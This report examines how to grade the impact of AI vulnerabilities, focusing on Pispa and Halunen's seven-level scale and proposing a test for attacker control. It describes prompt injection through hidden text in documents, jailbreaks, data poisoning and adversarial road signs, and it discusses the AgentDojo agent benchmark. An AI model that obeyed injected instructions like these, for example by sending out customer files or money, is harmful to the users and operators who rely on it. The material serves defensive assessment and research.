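# Grading the impact of AI vulnerabilities, from correct functioning to attacker-directed actions

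## What is an AI vulnerability, and what does a severity score measure?

An AI vulnerability is a weakness in an AI system that someone can exploit to make the system fail or misbehave. The weakness may lie in the model, its training data, or the ordinary software around it. Security teams grade vulnerabilities to decide which to fix first, because they cannot fix them all at once. For conventional software, they share a public list of known vulnerabilities and a standard severity score. No equivalent for AI is generally accepted yet. *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy* (Pispa and Halunen, 2024) proposes a partial equivalent, a seven-level scale for what an attacker can make an AI system do.

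### The basic terms

Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model, trained on past loans and their outcomes, to approve or reject loan applications. In most cases, no employee reviews the result. The model has a vulnerability if a slight change in how applicants describe their jobs, which would mean nothing to a loan officer, turns many rejections into approvals. An exploit is a working way to use that vulnerability, in this case an application with the wording that changes the result. The impact is what the exploit does to the system, which here is to make the model approve a loan it should have refused.

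Exploitability is how easily an attacker can get that far. It is high if anyone can do so through the bank's public web form, and much lower if the attacker first needs a copy of the model or an employee's password. Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024), in *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, list the skill an attack takes, the privileges it requires and the steps the attacker must perform. They add that, for AI, the privileges may include access to the model's parameters or training data.

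Severity is a judgement of how serious a vulnerability is, usually based on its impact and exploitability. Risk also depends on the circumstances of the organisation using the model. One bank may let an AI model grant small overdrafts, while another lets the same model grant mortgages and has already caught people trying to fool it. The vulnerability could have the same severity at both banks, but the second bank runs a far greater risk.

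Security specialists also sort impacts by whether the attacker damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that information stays with those entitled to it. Integrity means that the system and its data remain accurate and complete, and availability means that authorised users can reach the system when they need it.

### What the CVE list and CVSS are for

The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list lets people in different organisations be sure they are discussing the same flaw. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, the list holds one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, and partner organisations around the world assign and publish the records. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by the non-profit FIRST, ranks flaws with a score from 0 to 10. The US standards institute NIST gives the bands for version 3 in *Vulnerability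 Metrics*: low up to 3.9, medium up to 6.9, high up to 8.9, and critical from 9.0.

The base score, which is the core of the CVSS score, is deliberately general. According to FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, it reflects characteristics of the vulnerability that stay constant over time and assumes the reasonable worst case across the different places where people run the software. It therefore cannot account for what one bank lends or whom it employs to check. NIST states that CVSS is not a measure of risk, and FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* has a section on the same point.

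Security teams nonetheless use the score to set priorities, partly because there are so many flaws to deal with. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reports that the year's disclosures passed that number in November and argues that teams also need to know which flaws attackers are exploiting, which of their own systems are exposed and what the business could lose. Forecasts earlier in the year had ranged from about 50,000 to about 70,000 (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). NIST, whose National Vulnerability Database adds scores and product details to CVE records, could not keep up. In April 2026 it stopped routinely adding its own severity score and began to rely on the one from the organisation that assigned the record (Help Net Security, *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs*, 2026). Any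 scoring scheme for AI that needs long expert study of every case will add to the workload of analysts, who are already too few.

### The main kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's reference work (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Five kinds of attack matter most in this report.

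Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has altered to make a model misread them, like the job description that changes the loan decision. Tuovinen and Halunen (2024) describe a 2018 demonstration in which subtle physical changes to road signs caused a model to misread them, although people could still read them.

In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the data a model learns from, for instance by adding false repayment records to the bank's archive. The draft European standard *prEN 18282* distinguishes this from model poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts a ready-made component that developers use in training.

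In training data extraction, an attacker gets a model to reveal data it was trained on. For the bank, this would be the finances of past customers. *Position: Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2025) mentions a case in which a specific string of text led a language model to repeat sensitive training data.

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in content that an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if they came from its user or operator. If the bank adds a language model to summarise applicants' documents, a hidden sentence in a payslip could influence the summary.

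A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. The attacker is usually the person talking to the model, such as an applicant who gets a bank's chat assistant to give advice on committing fraud.

The boundary between prompt injection and jailbreaks is blurred. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, defines prompt injection as any input, from a malicious actor or a legitimate user, that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, which includes most jailbreaks. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first in OWASP's list of the ten main risks for the third year running, although it would not make the list if the ranking used recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes the low count to teams working so hard against prompt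 injection that few clean exploits reach a public database. This is plausible but hard to check, because the count would also be low if the threat were smaller than practitioners believe.

### What changes when a model can act

The bank's original model can return only two answers, so the worst an attacker can get from its decisions is a wrong answer. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools such as email, files, a browser or a command line. If the bank turns its document-reading model into an agent, the hidden sentence in the payslip might lead it to send out another customer's file or alter a record. The model's weakness is the same as before, but an attack can do more harm because the bank has connected the model to tools.

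OWASP calls the added problem excessive agency and traces it to excessive functions, permissions and autonomy. According to Coker, it rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 list. For prompt injection, OWASP similarly advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and what its outputs can reach.

Bieringer and colleagues argue that agents also make attacks harder to describe. A harmful action need not follow directly from a harmful input, because a state the agent reaches along the way can trigger it. An agent may also contain several models, any of which could be the source of the fault. Their example is a self-replicating AI worm, which spreads as agents pass malicious inputs to one another. To reproduce such a case, an investigator would need to know the affected models and the environment each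 ran in. Bieringer and colleagues knew of no reporting procedure that captured all of this.

### Why ordinary scoring fits AI badly

Some of the difficulty comes from how AI systems acquire their behaviour. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research institute RAND, identifies 31 classes of vulnerability in generative AI. Most differ fundamentally from traditional software flaws, and they often arise from probabilistic learning, the make-up of the data and trade-offs in training rather than from errors in code. An attack on such a system may work on one attempt and fail on the next, so a single test establishes little. The report recommends randomised simulations and large-scale behavioural tests instead.

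A model's learned behaviour can also change over time, while the CVSS base score is based on characteristics assumed to stay constant. A bank that retrains its loan model every few months may remove a vulnerability, or make it worse, without anyone changing the code. Fazelnia and colleagues suggest rescoring AI vulnerabilities periodically, with automated tools that track changes in behaviour. They acknowledge that the right interval is unsettled and that continuous monitoring would require a lot of computation.

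An engineer can usually find and patch a software bug, and the CVE record can name the affected versions. An AI vulnerability often can't be traced to a line of code. Bieringer and colleagues point out that adversarial examples may work against any model that takes input, and researchers often know dozens or even hundreds of methods for producing them. It is therefore unclear whether a record should cover the weakness that all such models share, the bank's particular model, or each input that fools it. The cause may also be impossible to prove, since the fault could come from polluted data, code, or reused weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Outsiders can rarely help because companies keep their models and data confidential.

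Alhajjar and colleagues conclude that many AI vulnerabilities can be only partially patched, and recommend continuous monitoring and safeguards in the surrounding design. Severity scores are usually used to decide which vulnerabilities to repair first, so they are less useful when a full repair isn't possible.

The contrast with conventional software has limits. AI systems contain plenty of ordinary code, and the CVE list can cover flaws in it. For example, Bieringer and colleagues cite a 2023 record for TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library. DSIT's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), which the British government commissioned, accordingly separates software vulnerabilities from those specific to AI. The RAND team also notes that some architectural weaknesses in traditional computing persist across versions, much as those in AI do.

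Control is another problem. When conventional software starts taking actions that nobody ordered, its owner has reason to suspect an attack. But the bank bought the loan model to approve and reject people without supervision. Pispa and Halunen treat this as normal for an AI system, so they don't count the owner's lack of control as a malfunction. They measure how far the system has departed from its creator's original intention. This seems right for the loan model, but the assessor must know what the creator intended. With a learned system, that may be no more than a rough aim, such as approving people who will repay.

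The same model can also be used in very different settings. Bieringer and colleagues imagine an attacker making a vision system confuse red and green, which matters a great deal in an autonomous vehicle and very little at a supermarket checkout that is telling apples apart. Scoring the reasonable worst case works tolerably well for a program with a known range of uses. But a general-purpose model might be used in a clinic or a video game, so its worst case is nearly always grave, and scoring on that basis would push most vulnerabilities towards the top of the scale.

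An illustrative record by Fazelnia and colleagues has this problem. It describes membership inference, an attack that determines whether a particular item was in a model's training data. They score it 9.0 out of 10, or critical, because it exposes confidential information, has medium exploitability and affects a broad range of applications. But the data in their example are a well-known public collection of handwritten digits, so learning that an item was in the training data reveals almost nothing. If the model had been trained only on the files of borrowers who defaulted, the same attack would reveal that a named person had defaulted.

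Fazelnia and colleagues also object that an AI vulnerability can make decisions worse without directly affecting confidentiality, integrity or availability, the impacts that CVSS measures. But Bieringer and colleagues class adversarial examples as attacks on integrity, so these categories can cover more AI vulnerabilities than the objection suggests. Even so, the bank would learn little from the label "loss of integrity" about how bad its lending decisions have become.

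Researchers disagree about how much of the existing system for handling software vulnerabilities to keep for AI. Bieringer and colleagues say attempts to adapt it are "doomed to fail". They want an independent body to collect reports of which weaknesses attackers actually exploit, since nearly all models are already known to have some. Fazelnia and colleagues would build a separate AI database like the existing one, with added fields for the model and its data, while Alhajjar and colleagues recommend bringing AI vulnerabilities into global standards. In practice, these proposals differ less than that quote suggests, because Bieringer and colleagues also mainly ask for fuller records of the model, its data and its use. Their case also relies partly on a prediction that AI will produce more security incidents than conventional software, though they grant that conventional incidents are still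 more common. None of the three groups offers a finished way to score severity.

### What the seven levels grade

Pispa and Halunen do not offer a severity score either. In their assessment, the assessor first identifies the stage at which the vulnerability occurs: development, training or deployment. The assessor then names the qualities it undermines, such as accuracy, fairness or privacy. Finally, the assessor assigns an impact level, from Level 1, where the system performs correctly, to Level 7, where the attacker directs actions outside the system's bounds.

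The level depends on how far the system's behaviour goes beyond its original design and how much control the attacker has over it. For the loan system, an assessor would ask whether the attacker can choose which applications succeed or can only disrupt the decisions, and whether the effects are limited to loan assessment or reach something else, such as the bank's customer database. The level does not depend on how easy the attack is or how much harm it does. In Pispa and Halunen's example of a vehicle, an attack that disables collision avoidance would be at Level 3 and one that gives some control over the infotainment system would be at Level 7, even though losing collision avoidance can be much more severe.

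## What are the seven levels of impact?

Pispa and Halunen, both of Finland's National Defence University, published the scale in June 2024 in the proceedings of the European Conference on Cyber Warfare and Security. It is part of a three-stage evaluation they developed because they were dissatisfied with earlier frameworks.

### What earlier frameworks lacked

Of the six earlier efforts Pispa and Halunen reviewed, only AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, is meant to classify AI vulnerabilities. Anyone can submit an entry to it. Its taxonomy has three broad domains: security, ethics and performance.

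The other five mostly describe attacks or offer advice. MITRE ATLAS, for example, catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems. A vulnerability that makes several techniques possible would have to appear in it several times. Pispa and Halunen also find ATLAS too detailed to show quickly which part of a system is weak. They find little beyond general guidelines in Google's Secure AI Framework, and the OWASP guide lists attacks without classifying the weaknesses behind them.

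Marcus Comiter's 2019 report *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* sorts attacks by whether people can perceive them and whether they are physical or digital. Pispa and Halunen reject this as a way to classify vulnerabilities, because the answers depend on how stealthy a particular attack is and where an organisation uses the system. They want to keep Comiter's idea that the attacker's intentions affect severity, but their own scale measures how much the attacker can control.

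The seven levels are based most heavily on a framework from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The framework covers an AI system from the business reason for building it to maintenance and retraining, and it lists the qualities a trustworthy system should have.

Their main complaint about AVID is that it considers only the development phase, so it has no place for a weakness that appears later, perhaps because a sensor is deteriorating. This seems overstated. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, list six lifecycle stages in AVID's taxonomy, and the last is deployment. They reproduce a 2025 entry with that label, about a model that showed geopolitical bias when it judged the tone of a neutral sentence. But they also repeat the claim that AVID does not cover deployment. AVID does lack a separate maintenance stage,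 so part of the complaint stands.

The quality of the entries is a bigger problem. In *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, Tuovinen and Halunen found fewer than 50 entries in 2024. One had only placeholder text in its details section, and another described a completely different case.

### The three stages of an evaluation

The assessor first decides which phase of the system's life the vulnerability belongs to, so that other organisations know which part of their own work to check. Development covers the hardware, software libraries and ready-made models that go into the system. Training covers the data and the learning process, including accidentally unrepresentative data. Deployment covers release, daily use and maintenance. It includes adversarial examples, attacks that reconstruct training data, and drift in a model that keeps learning.

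Pispa and Halunen prefer ENISA's longer lifecycle to AVID's, but they use only these three phases. The same problem can belong to different phases for different organizations. If a supplier trains a model on poisoned data and a bank then builds that model into its loan system, the problem belongs to training for the supplier and to development for the bank.

Next, the assessor names the attributes of trustworthy AI that the vulnerability undermines. There are seven:

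- Accuracy means that the model's predictions match reality.
- Fairness means that decisions rest on evidence and not on bias.
- Privacy covers personal data, and also the model's weights and training data.
- Reliability means that similar inputs produce similar results.
- Resiliency is the ability to function during an attack and recover afterwards.
- Robustness is the ability to maintain a minimum acceptable performance during an attack.
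- Safety is the prevention of harm to people, the environment or society.

Resiliency and robustness overlap a good deal, so two assessors could easily disagree about which one applies. Pispa and Halunen leave out accountability, explainability, security and transparency because they think every vulnerability undermines all four. That is doubtful for explainability, since a bank might be able to work out exactly which words in a job description misled its loan model.

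The impact level is the last part of the result. If the wording works reliably, an assessor might record the job-description weakness as "deployment; accuracy and fairness; Level 5".

### The levels one by one

The examples in this table are Pispa and Halunen's own.

| Level | What the system does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Performs correctly, or other controls correct any deviation in time | None given; mostly for vulnerabilities recorded for information |
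| Level 2 | Works as intended, but at reduced capacity | Less accurate predictions, noisier results, slow responses, abnormal computing costs |
| Level 3 | Takes no action or becomes unavailable | Logic bombs, denial-of-service attacks, malformed data that clog the system, analysis too poor to support a decision |
| Level 4 | Takes undirected actions within bounds | A self-driving vehicle behaves erratically; a loan system misjudges applications, but the attacker cannot choose which |
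| Level 5 | Takes directed actions within bounds | A self-driving vehicle brakes or accelerates on command; a loan system always approves or rejects the applications the attacker chooses |
| Level 6 | Takes undirected actions out of bounds | The attack corrupts databases connected to the system; a robot flails about beyond its normal limits of movement |
| Level 7 | Takes directed actions out of bounds | The attacker installs software on the machines that run the system, or takes full control and disables its safety systems |

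The first three levels describe how much of the system's normal function remains. The other four depend on whether the attacker chose the action and whether the action stayed within bounds.

A vulnerability at Level 1 can still become dangerous. Suppose the job-description trick fools the bank's model, but an employee reviews every approval and catches the mistakes. The impact is then Level 1. If the bank stops the reviews, the level rises even though the model is the same, so an assessor cannot rate a model without knowing what other controls surround it. Pispa and Halunen want to keep such vulnerabilities on record because a change in the system's surroundings, or a second vulnerability, may make them easier to exploit or more harmful.

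Level 2 includes attacks that leave the results intact but make them slower or more expensive to produce. At Level 3, users lose the system's normal function. Pispa and Halunen include cases where the system still produces an analysis but nobody could base a meaningful decision on it. A loan model that began approving and rejecting people more or less at random would be at Level 3.

From Level 4 upwards, the attacker makes the system do things. At Level 4, the attacker can trigger actions the system might normally take, such as steering a car or rejecting a loan, but can't choose which ones. The loan example could arguably also be at Level 2, which includes less accurate predictions, and Pispa and Halunen set no threshold between the two. At Level 5, the attacker can choose which action the system takes. An attack that lets an applicant get a particular loan approved is at this level, even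 if the system can still only approve or reject loans.

Level 6 covers effects beyond the system's bounds that the attacker cannot fully control. The two examples involve different kinds of bounds, since a connected database lies outside the AI system, while a robot's arm is part of it but has moved further than it should. Pispa and Halunen place both above Level 5, so their scale gives more weight to leaving the bounds than to attacker control.

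The paper describes Level 7 as "essentially" full control of the system. It applies the level less strictly when comparing two vehicle attacks, giving it to an attacker with only "some control" of the infotainment system.

### The altered traffic signs

Pispa and Halunen demonstrated the method by rating two published attacks, neither of which concerns a flaw in a particular product. They explain that rating such a flaw would have required information that companies do not publish or that public databases do not record.

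*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes one of the attacks, in which posters or stickers on road signs made image classifiers give a wrong answer that the researchers had chosen in advance. One classifier read a real stop sign with stickers on it as "Speed Limit 45" in all the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car. A second classifier, trained mainly on German signs, read an altered stop sign as a speed limit of 80 in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the video frames.

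Pispa and Halunen assign this attack to deployment, because cars would encounter the altered signs in ordinary use. It undermines the attributes of accuracy and safety. They rate its impact "level 3", meaning undirected actions within the system's normal limits. The attacker has chosen what the classifier reads, but a car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit will not necessarily accelerate to that speed. Pispa and Halunen would raise the rating to "level 4" if the attacker made a speed-limit sign look like a stop sign, since the car would most likely brake.

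The experiment gives good reason for this caution. No car acted on the classifiers' output. Eykholt and colleagues filmed the signs with a smartphone on a car travelling at up to 20 miles an hour, and in the main tests they cropped the images to the signs by hand. When they later used a partly random crop, the classifiers gave the chosen wrong answer less often, averaging 70% for one and 60% for the other.

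They tried to make a right-turn sign look like a stop sign, but did not try this with a speed-limit sign. The classifier read the right-turn sign as a stop sign from 11 of 15 positions and misread it in some other way from the remaining four. Its confidence in the "stop" reading ranged from 0.13 to 0.52 out of 1, so a car that compares several frames before it acts might not brake. The case for the higher rating is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that stop signs can be disguised.

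### The numbering fault

The ratings for the traffic signs do not match the numbered list. Undirected actions within bounds are fourth on the list, and directed actions within bounds are fifth. The third entry is a system that has become unavailable, which does not fit Pispa and Halunen's description of the signs.

They write that the scale "starts at zero" so that it can include vulnerabilities recorded only for information. The printed list runs from 1 to 7, but the traffic-sign ratings clearly count from zero. Perhaps they drafted the list as 0 to 6 and formatting changed the numbers, though this is a guess. This report uses the printed numbering, which puts a stop sign that the car reads as a speed limit at Level 4 and a speed-limit sign that it reads as a stop sign at Level 5.

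Adding one to every rating in the paper would not make them all match the printed list, because Pispa and Halunen count the levels from 0 in some places and from 1 in others. For example, they compare the loss of collision avoidance, at level 3, with partial control of the infotainment system, at level 7. Those numbers already fit the printed list, and a scale from 0 to 6 would have no level 7.

Anyone who copies a "level 3" rating for the stop sign attack into a database would be recording an attack that shuts the system down, when the actual concern is that the car keeps driving and does the wrong thing.

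### The hardware trojan

The other test case is harder to convert. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on the Reconfigurable Interconnections*, built a malicious circuit into a chip that runs image classifiers. This hardware trojan stays inactive until a particular condition occurs, then sends data along the wrong paths inside the chip, so the classifier's calculations come out wrong. It increased the logic circuitry in use by only 0.27%, which would make it hard to notice.

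Pispa and Halunen assign the hardware trojan to the development phase, because an attacker could slip the altered hardware into the supply chain of the organisation building the system. They list accuracy, fairness, reliability and robustness as at risk, since the chip no longer performs the calculations its designer specified. The loss of accuracy is well documented. The risk to fairness is more speculative, because Hou and colleagues tested the trojan on small pictures of objects and handwritten digits and did not examine whether the errors would harm some groups of people more than others.

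Pispa and Halunen rate the trojan's impact as "level 1 or 2", depending on how much it changes the calculations and how the system uses the classifier. This time they add no description, so it is unclear how they are numbering the levels. If they mean the printed numbers, the system either performs correctly or works at reduced capacity. If they are counting from zero, they mean Level 2 or Level 3, so the system either works at reduced capacity or is effectively unavailable.

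The experimental results give some help. Hou and colleagues tested three classifiers that normally get between 86.82% and 98.21% of images right. In one version of the attack, a setting that the chip uses for its normal work activated the trojan, and accuracy fell to between 8.93% and 10.00%. That is about what guessing would achieve with ten possible answers. In another version, a pattern in the image activated it, and accuracy fell only to between 72.73% and 86.20%. (The paper's abstract presents 8.93% and 86.20% as the size of the loss, but the detailed results make clear that they are the accuracy that remained.)

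The milder version fits Level 2 well. The more damaging one fits Level 3, because nobody could make a meaningful decision with a classifier that does no better than chance. Both results suggest that Pispa and Halunen were counting from zero, as they do in the traffic-sign example that follows.

Counting from zero still seems more likely, but the text does not rule out the printed numbers. The better argument for them is that other controls might catch the errors, since Level 1 explicitly covers deviations that other controls correct. Pispa and Halunen also say that the rating depends on how the system uses the classifier. A weaker argument is that the system would nearly always perform correctly, because Hou and colleagues found that almost no ordinary image activated the trojan when it required a longer pattern. But the scale is supposed to measure what happens once someone exploits the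 vulnerability, so the trojan's inactivity before then should not lower the level.

The next table converts all the ratings in the paper.

| Case | Number in the paper | Printed numbering |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 3 | Level 4 |
| Speed-limit sign read as a stop sign | 4 | Level 5 |
| Hardware trojan | 1 or 2 | Level 1 or 2 if counted from one; Level 2 or 3 if counted from zero |
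| Collision avoidance disabled | 3 | Level 3 |
| Some control of the infotainment system | 7 | Level 7 |

### Why a level is not a severity

Pispa and Halunen warn that severity is "not necessarily the level on the impact scale", and use their two vehicle attacks as examples. They suggest that someone could later build a scoring system like CVSS on their taxonomy.

Pispa and Halunen foresee one main difficulty, which is that the consequences of an AI weakness depend heavily on context. The other two stages of the evaluation supply a little of that context. For the traffic signs, the safety attribute shows that people could be hurt, which Level 4 alone would not convey. Pispa and Halunen do not explain how to combine the three parts into a single score, or whether a threat to safety should count for more than a threat to accuracy.

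### Who has used the scale

No later work appears to have rated vulnerabilities with the seven levels, although Pispa and Halunen ended their paper by calling for a systematic trial on existing ones. Only one later paper appears to cite the scale. In it, Krawczyk and colleagues at Orange Innovation Poland say they think the taxonomy could be a basis for threat intelligence on AI (shared information about attackers, their methods and the weaknesses they use). They summarise its three stages and repeat the traffic-sign example, but they give only the phase and the attributes, not the level, so they neither repeat nor correct the numbering fault.

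Halunen did not use the scale in his later paper with Tuovinen either, although they thank Pispa for suggestions. They searched six databases and found six incidents in which someone had deliberately exploited a weakness in an AI component and caused real harm. In one, criminals got past the facial recognition of a Chinese local government's tax system and made $77 million from fraudulent invoices. Another 27 incidents partly met their criteria, and most of these were demonstrations by people with no malicious intent. A trial of the scale could start with these cases, though some database entries may have too little detail to show how much control the attacker had.

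## When is output merely degraded, and when is the attacker in control?

The only difference between Levels 4 and 5, and between Levels 6 and 7, is that at the higher level the attacker chose what the system did. Pispa and Halunen illustrate this difference with examples, but an assessor also needs a way to establish whether the attacker made that choice. A single incident is rarely enough to show it. If the bank's loan model approves a bad application during an attack, the attacker may have chosen that outcome, or may have disturbed the model and got lucky.

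### From any error to a chosen one

Researchers who study attacks on machine learning have long separated untargeted attacks from targeted ones. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, and a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the wrong answer the attacker wanted. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, set out four goals for someone attacking a classifier:

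- Confidence reduction makes the model less sure of its answer, which may still be right.
- Misclassification changes the answer to any other answer.
- Targeted misclassification produces an input, of whatever kind, to which the model gives a chosen answer.
- Source/target misclassification makes the model give a chosen answer to a particular input.

In targeted misclassification, the attacker can invent the input. Papernot and colleagues cite an image of noise that a classifier confidently labeled a television. In source/target misclassification, the attacker alters an existing input. For example, small changes to a picture of a vehicle led a classifier to label it an ostrich. A fraudster with a made-up identity could use either method against the bank, but a real applicant, whose income and debts the bank can check, needs source/target misclassification.

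The goals can also be written as conditions. Let F be the model, X an input and Y = F(X) the model's normal answer. The attacker adds a change δ to the input. An untargeted attack needs only F(X + δ) ≠ Y, while a targeted attack needs F(X + δ) = Y*, where Y* is the answer the attacker chose. Papernot and colleagues looked for small changes that met the targeted condition. They made a small network that reads handwritten digits mistake one digit for another of their choice 97.10% of the time, altering 4.02% of the input on average. Because they tried every digit as a target, the result shows that the model's answer followed their choice.

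A later survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), lists the same four goals in order of increasing complexity. This order reflects how hard each goal is for the attacker to achieve, which doesn't necessarily match how much harm it causes. For example, a car that mistakes a stop sign for any other sign may be as dangerous as one that mistakes it for a sign the attacker chose.

The goals fit the seven levels fairly well if the system acts on the model's answer. Lower confidence would leave the loan system at Level 1 if it still made the same decisions on time, or at Level 2 if the bank sent every doubtful application to an employee and applicants had to wait. An arbitrary misclassification would usually be at Level 4, and one the attacker chose would usually be at Level 5.

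When a model has only two possible answers, however, any wrong answer is also a specific answer. If the loan model would have rejected an application, the only mistake it can make is to approve it. The attacker's only choice is then which applications the model gets wrong, and Pispa and Halunen separate their two loan examples on this basis.

### Attacker objectives in NIST's taxonomy

NIST's reference work on adversarial machine learning (2025) lists three attacker objectives for predictive systems such as the loan model. In an availability breakdown, the attacker disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system. In an integrity violation, the attacker forces the system to make predictions that "align with the adversary's objective". In a privacy compromise, the attacker obtains restricted information about the training data or the model. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev,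 2025) adds a fourth objective for generative AI, misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's use.

The distinction between availability and integrity superficially resembles the one between degraded output and attacker control. Tabassi of NIST described it in nearly those terms when discussing an earlier edition in GovCIO's *AI Risk Framework Can Help Mitigate Machine-Learning Threats*. She counted poisoning attacks that make a model worse on all inputs as attacks on availability, and those that affect a small set of inputs chosen by the attacker as attacks on integrity.

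But an attacker can have an objective without having control. If the attacker wants the bank to make bad decisions, any bad decision serves that objective, including ones the attacker could not have predicted. Vassilev's examples of integrity violations include summaries that are randomly wrong, and random errors count as undirected on the seven-level scale. An assessor therefore can't tell from the label "integrity violation" in a database whether a vulnerability belongs at Level 4 or Level 5.

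An attacker who can shut a system down at a chosen moment has a good deal of control, but the result is still an availability breakdown, so Pispa and Halunen would put it at Level 3.

### A test for control

A workable test for attacker control is to vary what the attacker asks for, keep the system and the attacker's access the same, and check whether the outcome changes with the request. The attacker must state each request before the attack, because otherwise they could claim afterwards that whatever happened was what they wanted.

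Here is a constructed example. A tester takes 100 loan applications and tosses a coin for each one to decide whether the attacker should try for an approval or a rejection. The attacker then tries to obtain the 100 verdicts on the list. If the attack gives no control, about 50 verdicts will match anyway, however many loans the model normally approves. The tester can subtract this share and rescale the rest, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means every verdict matches:

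control score = (match rate − 0.5) / 0.5

| Matching verdicts out of 100 | Match rate | Control score |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The attacker with 52 matches hasn't demonstrated any influence, because chance alone would produce at least that many about 38% of the time. Chance would produce 70 or more only about once in 25,000 tests, so the attacker with 70 matches clearly has some influence, though the model still doesn't return the verdict they asked for on 30 applications. The attacker with 95 matches nearly always gets the verdict they ask for.

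For a system with k possible outcomes, each equally likely to appear on the list, the chance rate is 1/k and the score becomes (match rate − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k). A match rate of 0.52 gives a score of 0.04 with two outcomes, barely above chance, and about 0.47 with ten.

The result also depends on whether the tester lets the attacker leave some applications alone. Suppose an attack can only turn rejections into approvals. If the attacker has to use it on every application, all 100 will be approved, about 50 will match the list, and the score will be close to zero, even though the attack would be useful to a fraudster who wants approvals. If the attacker can choose which applications to attack, and the model would have rejected all 100, the attacker can attack only those marked for approval and match the whole list. The second version of the test is fairer because real attackers can make that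 choice.

The tester should also measure the action the whole system takes. The altered stop sign gave attackers control over the classifier's reading but not necessarily over the car, so Pispa and Halunen treated the car's behaviour as undirected. In other cases the misreading leads more directly to the action. NIST gives the example of confusing lane markings that make a vehicle veer off the road. The attacker in that case can roughly predict what the vehicle will do.

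### Where "directed" should begin

Pispa and Halunen's wording supports two readings of how reliable an attacker's control must be. Their Level 5 loan system "always" approves or rejects the applications the attacker chooses, which would exclude even the attacker with a score of 0.90. But in their example of a car that reads a speed-limit sign as a stop sign, it was enough that the car would most likely brake. The stricter reading seems wrong because it would put an attacker who gets the chosen verdict 95 times out of 100 at the same level as one who produces random mistakes.

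Statistical significance alone would be too lax a condition. In a test of 10,000 applications, chance would almost never produce 5,200 matches, so the tester could be confident that the attacker had some influence. But the control score would be only 0.04, and the attack would be nearly useless for any single applicant.

A fixed cut-off, such as 0.5, would be consistent but would ignore how the attacker can use the weakness. A score of 0.40 may be of little use to an applicant with one chance to apply, but someone who can submit many applications under different names can tolerate some failures. CVSS has the same difficulty, since it rates a loss of integrity lower when the attacker cannot control the consequences but doesn't specify what percentage counts as control.

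The most defensible starting point is probably a result that chance does not explain and that is large enough to be useful to a realistic attacker. People could still disagree about what is realistic. Assessors could reduce the disagreement by writing the score next to the level (for example, "Level 5, control score 0.40"), so that readers can apply a stricter standard.

### What experiments on agents measure

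An agent can take so many different actions that it is much less likely to do what an attacker wants by chance. If the bank's agent sends a customer's file to the exact address named in a hidden instruction, 100 trials aren't needed to rule out coincidence. It is harder to grade how far an attack succeeded. The agent may fail at the user's task, start the attacker's task and give up, or complete the attacker's task. Two sets of experiments distinguish these outcomes.

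*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has four simulated settings in which an agent handles office work, Slack messages, travel bookings or bank transactions. The user gives the agent an ordinary task, such as paying a bill. The material the agent reads contains an injected instruction, such as one to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and it combines every task with every goal in the same setting to give 629 test cases. Each user task therefore appears with between five and nine attacker requests, much as the control test requires.

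AgentDojo reports three rates. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of attack test cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of those cases in which it achieves the attacker's goal. Fixed rules check the final state of the simulated accounts, because an AI judge might follow the injected instruction.

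Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes subtract utility under attack from 100% and call the result the untargeted attack success rate. The name can mislead because the models of 2024 completed fewer than 66% of the user tasks with no attack at all, so many of the failures it counts would have happened without an attacker. The drop from benign utility to utility under attack measures degraded output better, and for most models it was between 10 and 25 percentage points.

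Control varied widely with the setting. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases. In the travel setting, one attacker goal had a 0% success rate because it required the agent both to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and to email out the user's personal information, and the agent often did only one of these. This counts as a failure under the targeted rate, but an attacker who asked for a hotel booking and got it has directed the agent's action. A vulnerability can therefore be at Level 5 or above even when the targeted success rate is zero.

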